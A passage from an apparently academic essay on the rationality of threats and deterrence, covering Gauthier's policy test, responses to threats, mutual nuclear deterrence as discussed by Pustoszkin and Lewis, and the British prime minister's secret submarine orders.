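He then found a way to readmit some threats. Suppose a firm has a general policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Without the policy, each of its five competitors would cut its prices, and each cut would cost the firm 10. The policy deters four of them, but the fifth cuts its prices anyway, and retaliating would cost the firm another 15.

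If the firm retaliates, its total loss is 25. It would have lost 50 if it had never adopted the policy. Keeping to the policy therefore passes Gauthier's test, although the firm would have done better if it had never threatened the fifth competitor. If retaliating cost 45 instead of 15, the total loss would be 55 and keeping to the policy would fail the test.

The same reasoning rules out what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. Such a threat may look worthwhile beforehand because it is so unlikely to fail, but if it does fail, carrying it out costs more than she has gained or could still gain from the whole policy. A rational person can foresee this, so she cannot sincerely make the threat, even as part of a policy. In the nuclear example, retaliating costs another 900, so the policy would have to save her more than that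 elsewhere, which means preventing ten other attacks that would each have cost her 100.

Policies make threats possible, but a forward-looking theorist can still object to carrying out a threat that has failed. Gauthier supposes that retaliating may be bad for the firm even counting the effects on its reputation. The four competitors who left their prices alone will not change them because of what the firm does now. If the firm considers only what it can still affect, it should not retaliate, since that would cost it 15. Gauthier has to say, as he did about the toxin, that the commitment itself is the reason to act.

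It is also unclear how broad a policy has to be. If the firm could not tell beforehand which four of the five competitors would heed its threat, it had to threaten them all, and treating the five threats as one policy is reasonable. If it knew the fifth was reckless, it could have threatened only the other four, so it would not have this reason to treat the five threats as one policy.

### How the target should respond

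Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to respond to someone who makes threats with a policy of resisting them. In the story of the lane, suppose the farmer can see that his neighbour ignores all threats. A threat would gain the farmer nothing, so he maintains the lane alone. The neighbour gets 10 instead of the 7 he would have had by giving in.

But a commitment to resist is also a commitment to a costly act. If the farmer makes the threat anyway and means it, the neighbour gets 7 by giving in and 0 by resisting. From then on, giving in has better consequences, as handing over the coconut did for Parfit on his island. Resisting a single threat also fails Gauthier's test, because the neighbour would have been better off with no commitment to resist. Resisting could pass as part of a policy. The neighbour gains 3 from each threat the policy prevents and loses 7 from each one he has to resist,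 so the policy would have to prevent at least three threats for every one he resists.

If both men can commit themselves, the outcome depends largely on whose commitment the other sees first. A neighbour who learns that the farmer is already committed does best to give in, while a farmer who learns that his neighbour is already committed to resisting does best to make no threat. If each commits himself before he knows about the other, the lane goes to ruin and both get 0. If the farmer thinks there is a chance x that his neighbour will resist, his threat is worth 7(1 − x), which is more than the 4 he can get without it only if x is below about 43%.

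Gauthier suspects that threats would never be rational among fully rational people, and that this may be how threats differ from assurances. He does not try to prove it. The story of the lane shows that a proof would have to explain why rational people would become resisters before anyone became a committed threatener.

### When both sides deter each other

Unlike the farmers, two nuclear powers can each threaten retaliation while demanding only that the other not attack. In *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, a recent article in the Polish journal *Etyka*, Pustoszkin discusses the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that such threats can be rational for both. Each side would retaliate if attacked, and each can trust the other to act in its own interest, which includes not being bombed, so neither attacks.

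Pustoszkin points out several ways this can fail. One side may suspect that the other has moral scruples and is bluffing, and so risk an attack. The many people and institutions in a government may not all act on the same intention. One side may also wrongly believe that an attack has begun or is about to. She gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when neither John F. Kennedy nor Nikita Khrushchev wanted a war, but rising tension and a misunderstanding among submarine commanders nearly started one.

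False alarms can easily change the earlier calculation. Suppose the defender retaliates against an attack that never took place and the other side then retaliates in earnest, so that she loses the full 1,000. If e is the chance of this, commitment has an expected loss of

10 + 1,000e.

This is more than 50, the expected loss with no threat, when e is above 4%. A real intention to retaliate also makes such an accident more likely than a bluff does, because a bluffing leader would not give the order.

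### Deterring without a settled intention

Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. He compares it to a puzzle for Christians in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for one's own. Whoever accepts seems to be both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thinks a Christian should deny that the Devil can buy or sell salvation.

Lewis thinks it is just as unrealistic to suppose that a leader could know that retaliation would be useless. After a nuclear attack, she would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of her country would survive or whether the enemy would do more damage. A counterattack might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, or help to stop the war. It might also provoke another attack and kill vast numbers of people for nothing. Lewis thinks it could be right to launch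 one as the best gamble available. She could therefore intend to decide at the time and to counterattack only if that seemed right, and he thinks this intention is frightening enough to deter anyone.

Lewis's argument depends on that last claim, which is a judgement about the Soviet Union and the United States in 1984. If only the certainty of useless revenge would deter some enemy, the paradox would return. But he does show that the figures of 100 and 900 depend on knowledge that a real leader would not have.

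Pustoszkin looks for a solution that keeps all of Kavka's conditions and the Wrongful Intentions Principle. She distinguishes the intention to deter from the intention to retaliate. Deterring an attack is good, so intending to deter one is good too, even though retaliating and intending to retaliate are both wrong. A leader could carry out the intention to deter by bluffing, or by merely intending to have an intention to retaliate. In the second case, the leader keeps the weapons, staff and procedures ready but has not decided whether she would ever give the order.

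Many leaders may well be in this state of mind, but that does not solve the problem as Kavka set it up. Under his first condition, the defender probably needs a real intention to retaliate. An enemy shrewd enough to see through a bluff could presumably also see that she was undecided, just as the billionaire's scanner would distinguish someone who intends to drink the toxin from someone who only hopes to intend it by midnight. Pustoszkin herself says that a leader who does intend to retaliate is neither moral nor rational, which is very close to Kavka's second paradox.

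Her solution works if indecision is enough to deter, and one of her examples suggests how a government could make it enough. Each new British prime minister writes secret orders for the crew of a nuclear-armed submarine, to be followed if an attack kills both the prime minister and the deputy. The orders are destroyed unread when the prime minister leaves office. A prime minister could therefore order the crew not to retaliate, with very little chance of the enemy finding out. A government has less need of a real intention to retaliate the more secret it keeps such orders.
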